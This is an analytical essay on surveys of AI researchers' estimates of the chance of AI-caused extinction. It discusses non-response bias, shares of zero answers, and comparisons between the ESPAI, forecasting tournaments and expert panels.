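| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% | 41.5% |
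| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% | 52.0% |

Citations and PhD dates make little difference to the answers, but time in the field seems to matter more. Just over half of people with twenty or more years in their field answered below 5%, making them the only group in the table with a median under 5%.

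The experience groups overlap, since everyone with twenty years in a field also has at least five, so the gap between newcomers and veterans looks smaller than it is. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years. If half of all respondents had at least five years' experience and 54.4% of that half answered 5% or more, about 61% of the newer half must have done so to give 57.8% overall.

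However, the 48.0% figure for veterans probably comes from few people. A chart of HLMI forecasts by time in the field covers only 208 respondents. About 62% of all respondents received the HLMI question, so perhaps 340 people in total reported their time in the field. Even if one in six of them had worked in the field for twenty years, the figure's margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. Among people who started a PhD by 2003, whose careers were of similar length, 54.7% answered 5% or more.

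Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. That is fair for citations and PhD dates, but the evidence on time in the field is too limited to tell. If longer-serving researchers are less worried, experience may have made them sceptical, or people who entered the field twenty years ago may have differed from today's newcomers from the start.

### Region, employer and prior thought

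On the outcome question, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every group Grace and colleagues compared by region, employer or prior thought. Because so many answers are exactly 5%, the equal medians are only weak evidence that the groups hold similar views.

On the extinction questions, people who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. Yet on the outcome question the Asian group was, if anything, more hopeful than the North American one, with a median of 15% rather than 10% for an extremely good outcome, and 10% rather than 15% for "on balance bad". The higher extinction median may reflect only a small difference in opinion, since a few extra answers of 10% can raise a median from 5% to 10%.

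The median answer to the extinction questions was 5% among both academics and industry researchers. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes than men, whether good or bad, so they may be more likely to give low probabilities to the worst outcome category.

Respondents also reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. On the extinction questions, the median answer was 9% among those who had thought about this "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5% among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little". With a median of 9%, at most about half of the first group answered 10% or more, so the two groups may not be far apart. But near-zero answers don't seem especially common among people who have thought about the subject a lot.

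Answers to the outcome question can't confirm this, because in the published breakdowns by prior thought, the shares of respondents who answered above 10% contradict the medians. The 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues contains the same conflicting figures. If the rows for good and bad outcomes were accidentally swapped in the table of shares, correcting the swap would make three of its four figures fit the medians. The fourth would still conflict, because 68% of respondents who had thought little would have answered above 10%, although their median is 5%. Neither table is reliable enough to quote yet.

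### Familiarity with safety research

Field asked 111 AI experts what they believed about AI and how well they knew certain technical terms. Most were NeurIPS authors, and the rest included PhD students, a few LinkedIn contacts and fellows of a Cambridge programme on AI safety. The results show which opinions are more common among experts with low concern, but not who would answer 0%, because Field didn't ask for a probability of extinction.

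Respondents rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation. Across both clusters, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so many people must have found the risks both exaggerated and worth attention. That view would fit an answer of 1% or 2% better than 0%.

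One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity with the term accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion.

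The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the 26 people who knew the term well or fairly well, only about four (15%) agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. The sample included eight to ten safety researchers, most of them recruited through the safety programme. If they all knew the term and disagreed with the statement, about 24% of the other people who knew it agreed. That is still well below 41%, but this comparison uses only about 17 people who knew the term.

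Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between familiarity and concern would look the same if worried people had sought out that research. Researchers who fear losing control of AI have more reason to learn what "scalable oversight" means than those who dismiss the fear. Some people may also have chosen a career in safety because of their philosophical interests, and then acquired both the vocabulary and the concern. Grace and colleagues give the same warning about their own comparison of respondents by how much prior thought they had given the subject.

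An experiment can separate these explanations, and Field included a small one. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, continued past the reading, and a short excerpt is a weak substitute for years of study. The result counts against the idea that a single good argument would convert most sceptics, but it doesn't show whether deeper knowledge would.

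Many researchers explain the disagreement the opposite way. In the 2023 ESPAI, 55% of the 671 people asked said that others' concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. Respondents to Field's survey who didn't know the safety literature could likewise argue that some people fear AI because they don't know how it works.

### The case that unconcerned researchers stayed away

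About 22% of the researchers contacted answered the ESPAI in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. If those who did not respond hold different views from those who did, the results have non-response bias.

Scientific American reports that Thomas Dietterich declined the 2023 survey after reading its questions, objecting that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also disliked being told to assume that HLMI will be built and thought that almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. That last claim goes too far, since a median of 0% would have been hard to use in this way, and the general extinction question doesn't include the assumption. But the objection could cause non-response bias even if it is wrong. If many people declined for the same reason and would have given low answers, the published figures are too high.

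Two other researchers interviewed for the article show why critics of the survey can't simply be counted as sceptics missing from its results. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam also considers the questions "baseless speculation" about extinction, but took part, so the results include van Erven's answers, though van Erven later regretted participating. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because Mitchell doesn't generally reply to strangers who email asking for more work.

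*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A commenter called lilly argued that many AI researchers aren't worried about AI, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently. Lilly added that leading medical journals generally want survey response rates above 60%. Grace replied that the invitation hadn't been that specific about the topic, and asked why lilly's impression of the field, which came partly from conversations with two computer science professors, should be less biased than a survey.

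A low response rate doesn't by itself show how large the bias is. The error depends on two things:

error in the published share = fraction who did not respond × (respondents' share − non-respondents' share)

A response rate of 15% causes no error if non-respondents hold the same views as respondents. But if their views differ, most of the difference becomes error in the published figure, because 85% of the researchers did not respond.

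### How different the missing would have to be

In 2023 the invitation reached 18,459 working addresses; 2,778 people responded and 15,681 didn't. Assuming every respondent answered the outcome question, as nearly all did, about 1,606 of them (57.8%) put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

For the median of all 18,459 researchers to be at least 5%, half of them, or about 9,230, would have to answer 5% or more. Among respondents, 1,606 did, so 7,624 of the 15,681 non-respondents, or 48.6%, would have to do the same. The true median is below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have answered 5% or more, a share only nine points lower than among respondents.

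The third column of the next table expresses the same assumption as a ratio, the response rate among people who put the risk at 5% or more divided by the rate among people who put it below 5%.

| Non-respondents at 5% or more | All researchers at 5% or more | Ratio of response rates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.8% | 57.8% | 1.0 | 5% |
| 50% | 51.2% | 1.3 | 5% |
| 48.6% | 50.0% | 1.4 | On the edge |
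| 40% | 42.7% | 1.8 | Below 5% |
| 30% | 34.2% | 2.6 | Below 5% |
| 20% | 25.7% | 4.0 | Below 5% |

In the borderline case, about 17% of the more worried researchers and about 13% of the less worried ones responded, a difference too small to notice from a list of names.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to lilly with a calculation of this kind for the 10% threshold. If people who answered 10% or more were three times as likely to respond as the others, a published share of 40% would correspond to a true share of only about 20%. Christiano found a threefold or even a twofold effect implausible, because the invitation was about progress in AI and opinions usually have little effect on decisions they are only indirectly linked to. He thought an effect of about 1.5 was more realistic, since that was roughly the largest difference between demographic groups. The true share would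 then be 30% or 50%, depending on which group was more likely to respond.

That argument supports the claim that many researchers see a substantial risk, but it doesn't show that the median for all researchers is 5%. With a ratio of 1.5 at the 5% threshold, only about 48% of all researchers would give an answer of 5% or more, and the median would be slightly below 5%. With the same ratio in the other direction, the share would be 67%.

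A modest response bias could lower the published median from 5% to 3% or 4%, or to 2% if few people choose the numbers between 2% and 5%, but lowering it to near zero would take a much larger bias. On the general extinction question, at most a quarter of respondents answered below 1%. For the median of all researchers to be below 1%, at least 54% of non-respondents would have to hold views below 1%, more than double the share among respondents. People who would answer 1% or more would then have to be at least three times as likely to respond as everyone else.

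### AI Impacts' evidence

AI Impacts considers massive bias unlikely, mainly because the invitation was too vague for most people to know that the survey asked about extinction. Some could have guessed, since the emails included the organisers' names and links to earlier waves. In 2022 the team tried different logos and affiliations, including those of two institutes known for work on AI risk, and saw no systematic effect on response rates. This wasn't a careful experiment, as other parts of the emails changed too.

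In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. If all 492 would have answered below 5%, 49% of those who opened the survey would have been at 5% or more, and the median would have fallen below 5%. But only about 30 of them, or 6%, would have had to answer 5% or more to keep the median where it was. So people who left after seeing the questions almost certainly didn't change the result by themselves.

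AI Impacts also points out that 95% of respondents finished the survey. If the subject put many people off, more of them should have quit when they reached it. This is reasonable evidence about people who started the survey, but they had spent several minutes on it and expected a $50 reward. Someone who recognises the survey and deletes the email gives up much less. The evidence is also weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished.

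The best evidence concerns people who might have taken the survey because they were worried about AI. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the share from the AI safety community. If all 286 of these people had answered 5% or more, removing them would leave 1,320 of 2,492 people (53%) at 5% or more, so the median would still be 5%. The median was also 5% among people who had thought little about the subject. This also suggests that worried respondents don't explain the result, since people who had thought little about the subject are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey out of concern about AI.

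This rules out a crowd of enthusiasts as the source of the 5% median, but sceptics could still be underrepresented, because removing worried respondents doesn't add the unworried researchers who never took part. Those missing could include researchers who had thought hard about extinction and dismissed it, and others who had never thought about it and found the idea ridiculous.

Twelve people used the link in AI Impacts' 2024 invitation to explain why they weren't taking part. Two said they wanted, among other things, to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". In the FAQ, AI Impacts roughly estimates that such motives might account for 10% of non-respondents, but considers even this unlikely.

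Suppose that 10% of the 15,681 non-respondents in 2023 refused because of their opinions and would all have answered below 5%, while the rest resembled the respondents. The share of all researchers at 5% or more would then be 52.9%, and the median would still be 5%. The median would fall below 5% if these refusers made up more than about 16% of non-respondents. Two out of the twelve volunteers is 17%, but twelve volunteers are too few to show whether the share among all non-respondents is above or below 16%.

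### What the demographic comparison can detect

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

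This partly supports Mitchell's guess, reported by Scientific American, that a survey of this kind attracts more junior people. But highly cited respondents and industry researchers gave much the same answers as everyone else, so adding more of either group would hardly change the result. Women made up about one in ten of each sample. Even if the share of women answering 5% or more were 20 percentage points lower than the share of men, correcting for the missing women would lower the overall share by less than one point. Correcting for the missing researchers in Asia would, if anything, raise the extinction figures.

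Analysts can correct for these traits by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. This works only if, within each group, the people who responded have similar views to the people who didn't. Suppose that industry researchers who worry about AI are twice as likely to respond as industry researchers who don't. Giving industry respondents more weight would still overrepresent the worried ones. To fix this, analysts would need to weight by opinion about extinction itself, which they can't look up for people who didn't respond.

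### Skipped questions and refusals

Skipped questions are a much smaller problem because few answers are missing. In 2023, 2,704 of the 2,778 respondents answered the outcome question, and about 1,563 of them gave 5% or more. The share of all respondents at 5% or more would have been 56.3% if the other 74 had all answered below 5%, and 58.9% if they had all answered 5% or more. The median is therefore at least 5% whatever those 74 people would have answered.

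The same method is almost useless for people who did not take part. The share of researchers reached who would answer 5% or more is 8.7% if all 15,681 non-respondents would have answered below 5%, and 93.7% if none would have. The gap between the two limits equals the fraction of missing answers, which is under 3% for the outcome question and 85% for the survey as a whole. Any narrower range for the views of the whole field depends on a judgement about how strongly researchers' opinions affected whether they took part.

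About 1,030 researchers who had published at leading venues put an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more in 2023, and that count would stand however many sceptics did not respond. One of AI Impacts' aims is to test the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the count is enough to refute that claim, whatever the median is.

To get a larger share of people to answer, lilly proposed inviting a smaller random sample and paying each person more, perhaps $100. Christiano agreed that this could be a good way to measure the bias from nonresponse. Grace replied that the team had tried $100 in 2022 and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate, which lilly found hard to believe. AI Impacts' FAQ still lists paying some respondents much more than $50 as a possible improvement. A cheaper check would be to compare people who answered the first email with those who answered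 only after several reminders. If the late group gave more zeros, that would suggest that the people who never answered would have given even more.

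## Surveys that asked other questions or other people

Hardly any other survey of AI researchers can show whether the ESPAI's pattern appears elsewhere, because that requires letting people answer with a probability, including 0%, and counting how many answered 0%. Some organisers asked what worries people, some asked about a milder disaster or set a deadline, and most published only a median or only a mean.

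### Worries and preferences

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports the most recent result, that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This result doesn't show what probability they give to extinction. A researcher might want to slow down because even a 1% chance puts so much at stake, or might put the chance at 0% and be concerned about fraud or job losses.

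*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk when asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" This is the figure that people most easily mistake for a share of zeros. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, without offering payment, and analysed 4,260 responses. The reported response rate of 7.6%, about half that of the 2023 ESPAI, counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. The 5,318 who finished it were 5.3% of those invited.

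The question was open-ended, and 3,718 people answered it. The team sorted the answers by topic. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of answers, or about 126 people.

These figures show what researchers worry about most, not how likely they think it is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might worry more about AI filling elections with false stories, which they consider certain. This person would be among the 97% who didn't name existential risk, but also among the 38% who answered 10% or more to the ESPAI's outcome question in 2023. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% could still name it as the greatest worry because nothing else would be as bad.

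Only two small groups of answers help estimate how many of these researchers would answer 0% to an extinction question. The people who named existential risk presumably don't think it is impossible. Another 1.4%, about 52 people, wrote that nothing worries them, and most of them would probably answer 0% or close to it. Others with no worries may be among the 542 people who left the question blank. The share who would answer 0% could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to about 97%.

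The 3.4% is imprecise even as a ranking. The team could file one answer under as many as three topics, and the percentages for all the topics add up to about 137%, so some of the 126 people probably named another worry as well. But the team also kept separate topics for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%), all of which overlap with the ESPAI's extinction questions. Adding these three to existential risk gives at most 10.4%, and less if some answers fell under more than one of the four topics.

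Karanam, who did most of the sorting, describes the result in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". This overstates the result, because the survey shows only that most researchers are more concerned about something else. But Karanam adds that the 3% figure "doesn’t tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

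The survey raises doubt about what ESPAI respondents mean by 5%. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from fake news. If half of all researchers really believed the chance was that high, one might expect more than 3% to call it their greatest worry. The 3% figure fits Karger's suspicion that some people pick a percentage because it sounds small.

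People don't worry in proportion to expected deaths, and an open-ended question tends to bring to mind harms that are already happening. The 5% from the outcome question is also conditional on HLMI existing and has no deadline, so a researcher who expects HLMI in 2100 has little reason to worry about it now. The ESPAI's respondents showed the same priorities. In 2023, more than half said that AI's effect on misinformation deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and more than half also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

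O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they did not define, is inevitable. About 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. Around 5% of those who agreed worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the others, though these percentages represent few people in either group. Some zeros in other surveys may likewise come from people who doubt that such AI will ever exist.

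Optimism about AI does not show that a researcher would answer zero, either. In the same survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought that the risks are greater. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits. Similarly, in the 2023 ESPAI, nearly half of the net optimists gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%.

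The team's main objection to the ESPAI is that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as having privileged knowledge and hides how uncertain and divided they are. A headline of "5%" does hide the division, but the full set of answers shows it. A ranking also hides differences, because it can't separate people who dismiss extinction from people who consider it their second-greatest worry.

In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers in language processing whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and about 36% thought so. Its closeness to the 38% of ESPAI respondents who gave answers of 10% or more means little, because people disagree about how likely something must be to count as plausible. A researcher who thought the chance was 1% might have accepted or rejected the statement, so those who rejected it did not necessarily think the chance was 0%.

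### The expert panel of 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that collect probabilities from 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel (LEAP) also has about 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, and 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people take part each month, LEAP has no response rate comparable to the ESPAI's.

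The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts answered separately for a world where AI progresses slowly until 2030, and remains a capable assistant, and for one where it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best humans. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these expert medians:

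| AI progress until 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

At least half of the experts gave near-zero answers for the earliest date, putting the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 in the slow scenario at 0.08% (1 in 1,250) or less. The institute's summary doesn't give superforecaster medians for this question, or any quartiles, counts of zeros or separate figures for computer scientists.

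The same person could give 0.08% for 2030 in the slow scenario and 10% for 2100 in the rapid one, a 125-fold difference, without contradicting themselves. A near-zero answer is therefore weak evidence of someone's general view of AI unless the deadline and the assumed pace of progress are known.

The median answer to the ESPAI's 100-year question was 5%, between the panel's 2% and 10% for 2100. Anyone who gives 2% in the slow world and 10% in the rapid one must give an overall figure between the two, so the surveys' results are roughly similar. But the surveys asked about different events. The panel's question counted the loss of a tenth of humanity, which is much less than extinction and should make its figures higher. It didn't count permanent disempowerment without mass death, which should make them lower. We can't tell from the published medians how far these two differences cancel out.

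The panel also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster by the end of 2050, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some panellists expected early disasters to scare governments into adopting protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Researchers who reason this way might answer 0% or 1% in the ESPAI even though they expect AI to do serious damage.

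### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the one in Karger's report, provides the best count of zeros outside the ESPAI. It asked about extinction directly, defined as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Forecasters exchanged arguments, and the organisers rewarded them for their long-range answers under a scoring rule that compared the answers with those of other forecasters. These were the medians for disasters caused by AI:

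| Event | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |

The extinction medians come from 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. Seven people answered exactly 0 for extinction by 2100. If all seven belonged to these two groups, they were 6% of the 117 forecasters. In the same year, 25% of respondents to the ESPAI's outcome question answered 0%. The lowest 5% of nonzero answers about extinction by 2100 were about one in a million or smaller, and the highest 5% were 37% or more.

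In the tournament, people who considered the risk tiny mostly entered a tiny number rather than 0. This supports the idea that many ESPAI zeros are near-zero answers from people who didn't bother with decimals. It isn't proof, because superforecasters may avoid 0 out of habit. Many forecasting tournaments heavily penalize forecasters for calling an event impossible if it then happens, a penalty ESPAI respondents have never faced.

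The AI experts' 3% is fairly close to the ESPAI's 5%, especially since the 3% excludes disempowerment. However, the two figures aren't independent. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%, and experts unsure of their own view may have stayed near that number. The list didn't determine everyone's answer, since the superforecasters had the same list and their median was 0.38%.

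At least half of the superforecasters gave a zero or near-zero answer, compared with at most a quarter of researchers on the ESPAI's general extinction question. The tournament's deadline and stricter definition may explain part of this difference. But the tournament's AI experts answered under the same conditions, and their median was eight times that of the superforecasters, so the two groups must have weighed the arguments differently.

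### Earlier versions of the outcome question

Müller and Bostrom used a close forerunner of the ESPAI's outcome question in their survey of 2012 and 2013. As in the ESPAI, respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, the last of which was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They could answer only in whole percentages, so the survey could not record a near-zero answer such as 0.1%. Anyone who thought that was the chance had to pick 0% or 1%.

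Their paper gives means for this question, without medians or counts of zeros, but they put the anonymous answers online. The means differed a lot between the four groups they invited:

| Group | Answers | Response rate | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% |
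| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 18% |

The last two groups are the most like the ESPAI's respondents, and their means of 6% and 8% are close to the ESPAI's 9% in 2016 and 2023. The two groups had only 55 people in total, so the match could be partly luck. The overall mean of 18% is a poor estimate for AI researchers as a whole, because two-thirds of the answers came from conference participants, many of whom had gone to hear about artificial general intelligence.

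The most worried group also had the highest response rate. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so those participants knew who was asking. A sample can therefore be unusual despite a high response rate. Applying the medical journals' 60% standard that lilly mentioned would have favoured the least typical of the four groups.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a conference speaker and well-known critic of AI, refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 other people who hadn't answered, and got three more responses. All three expected HLMI earlier than the average in their group. Three people are too few to rule out non-response bias, and the comparison covers only dates, but the ESPAI's organisers could repeat this follow-up with more people.

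Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to machine learning researchers in 2019, between the first two ESPAI waves. The median probability given for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, so at least half of respondents answered 2% or less. In the 2023 ESPAI, only 42% answered below 5%. The results conflict by at least eight percentage points, but this is a smaller disagreement than the medians of 2% and 5% suggest. Few people answer 3% or 4%, so a small shift in responses can move the median from one to the other. Up to half of the 2019 respondents could have answered zero.

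A poll from about 1972 found a similar division. Müller and Bostrom quote the AI researcher Donald Michie, who asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". "Negligible" covers both zero and near-zero answers, so the poll can't show how many people thought a takeover impossible.

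Doubt about whether HLMI is possible may once have been a more common reason to dismiss the risk. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 50 of 123 participants (41%) said machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In the survey of 2012 and 2013, only 4% chose "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have an even chance of existing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. These surveys used different definitions and asked different people, so they don't show one group changing its mind. Still, few AI experts today could justify an answer of 0% just by saying that nobody will ever build such machines.

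### Groups with few low answers

In February 2026, people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, gave their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The organisers published the 59 answers they had permission to use. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, so it was broader than the ESPAI's. The lowest published answer was 5%, the highest was 95%, and the middle half ranged from 14% to 50%.

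The next table compares these answers with three other sets. The Harvard row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, whose respondents chose ranges instead of typing numbers. The median fell in the 40% to 60% range. The last row comes from Kauk, where language models could answer with any number of decimal places.

| Respondents | Median | Mean | Mean divided by median | Standard deviation |
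|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, general extinction question, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 3.2 | 23 |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | 34.1% | 1.4 | 24.2 |
| Audience at a Harvard event, 2026 | about 50% | 50.5% | about 1 | not reported |
| 241 language models, 2026 | 10.0% | 10.2% | 1.0 | 4.6 |

Judging by the standard deviations, the safety leaders disagreed with one another about as much as the machine learning researchers did. The safety leaders' mean was 9 percentage points above their median, and the researchers' mean was 11 points above theirs. The ratio of mean to median is much smaller for the safety leaders only because their median was 25%, compared with 5% for the researchers. So a mean three times the median doesn't show that ESPAI respondents are unusually divided.

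The safety leaders' high figures are unsurprising, since people rarely lead efforts to reduce a risk they consider negligible. The Harvard audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk. Neither group represents machine learning researchers in general, but their answers show what a distribution looks like when sceptics are rare.

The language models' median and mean agree for another reason, which is that their answers hardly vary. The middle 90% were between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including published expert surveys. If so, their 10% resembles an average of human opinion and isn't independent support for anyone's estimate.

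For comparison, Kauk calculated that the middle 90% of the researchers' own answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. This range gives a lower limit on the zeros in 2023, which the ESPAI's publications do not. Unless Kauk rounded a tiny fraction down, the lowest 5% of answers were all 0%, so at least 5% of the 1,321 respondents, or about 66 people, answered 0%. The inferred lower quartile is 1%, so at most a quarter answered below 1%, and the share of zeros for this question lies between about 5% and 25%. At least another 66 people answered 70% or more.

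### Agreement and conflict with the ESPAI

The ESPAI's own median may have risen from 5% in 2023 to 10% on at least one of its questions. The 10% figure comes from Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a web page that collects estimates of AI risk. The page cites a 2026 AI Impacts report on the survey's fourth wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and dates that wave to December 2024.

How much opinion changed depends on which question the 10% answers, and Globaia says only that the figure has no deadline. It can't be the loss-of-control question, whose median was already 10%. On the general extinction question, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more in 2023, so the median would have doubled if another three or four in every hundred had done so. On the outcome question the share was 38%, so doubling the median would have taken about twelve more in every hundred. Neither change would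 show how many respondents answered zero.

Of the other surveys, the 2012 and 2013 answers from the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors agree best with the ESPAI, because similar people were asked nearly the same question. The answers from the tournament's AI experts agree roughly, though these experts had seen earlier forecasts of 5%. Zhang and colleagues' 2% conflicts with the ESPAI and deserves more weight than its age suggests, because it also came from machine learning researchers. It makes it quite believable that a typical answer is somewhat below 5%.

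The superforecasters' 0.38% differs more from the researchers' forecasts, but superforecasters are a different group of people. The difference is a reason to doubt that the researchers' forecasts are accurate, but not that researchers gave them. The LEAP medians can't settle the matter until someone compares them with answers about the same event. The figures on worries, plausibility and policy can't be compared with the ESPAI's probabilities at all, and neither the 3% from O'Donovan and colleagues nor the 36% from Michael and colleagues is evidence about whether zeros are widespread.

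No known share of zeros is higher than the 25% from the 2022 outcome question. The share was about 6% in the tournament, 0% among the safety leaders, and between 5% and 25% on the ESPAI's general question. Those three questions asked for the probability of a single event, while the outcome question had five boxes, which make it easy to leave a zero in the last one. The respondents also differed, so the boxes may not be the whole explanation. Anyone who quotes the 25% as the share of researchers who rule out extinction from AI is relying on the question that made it easiest to answer zero.
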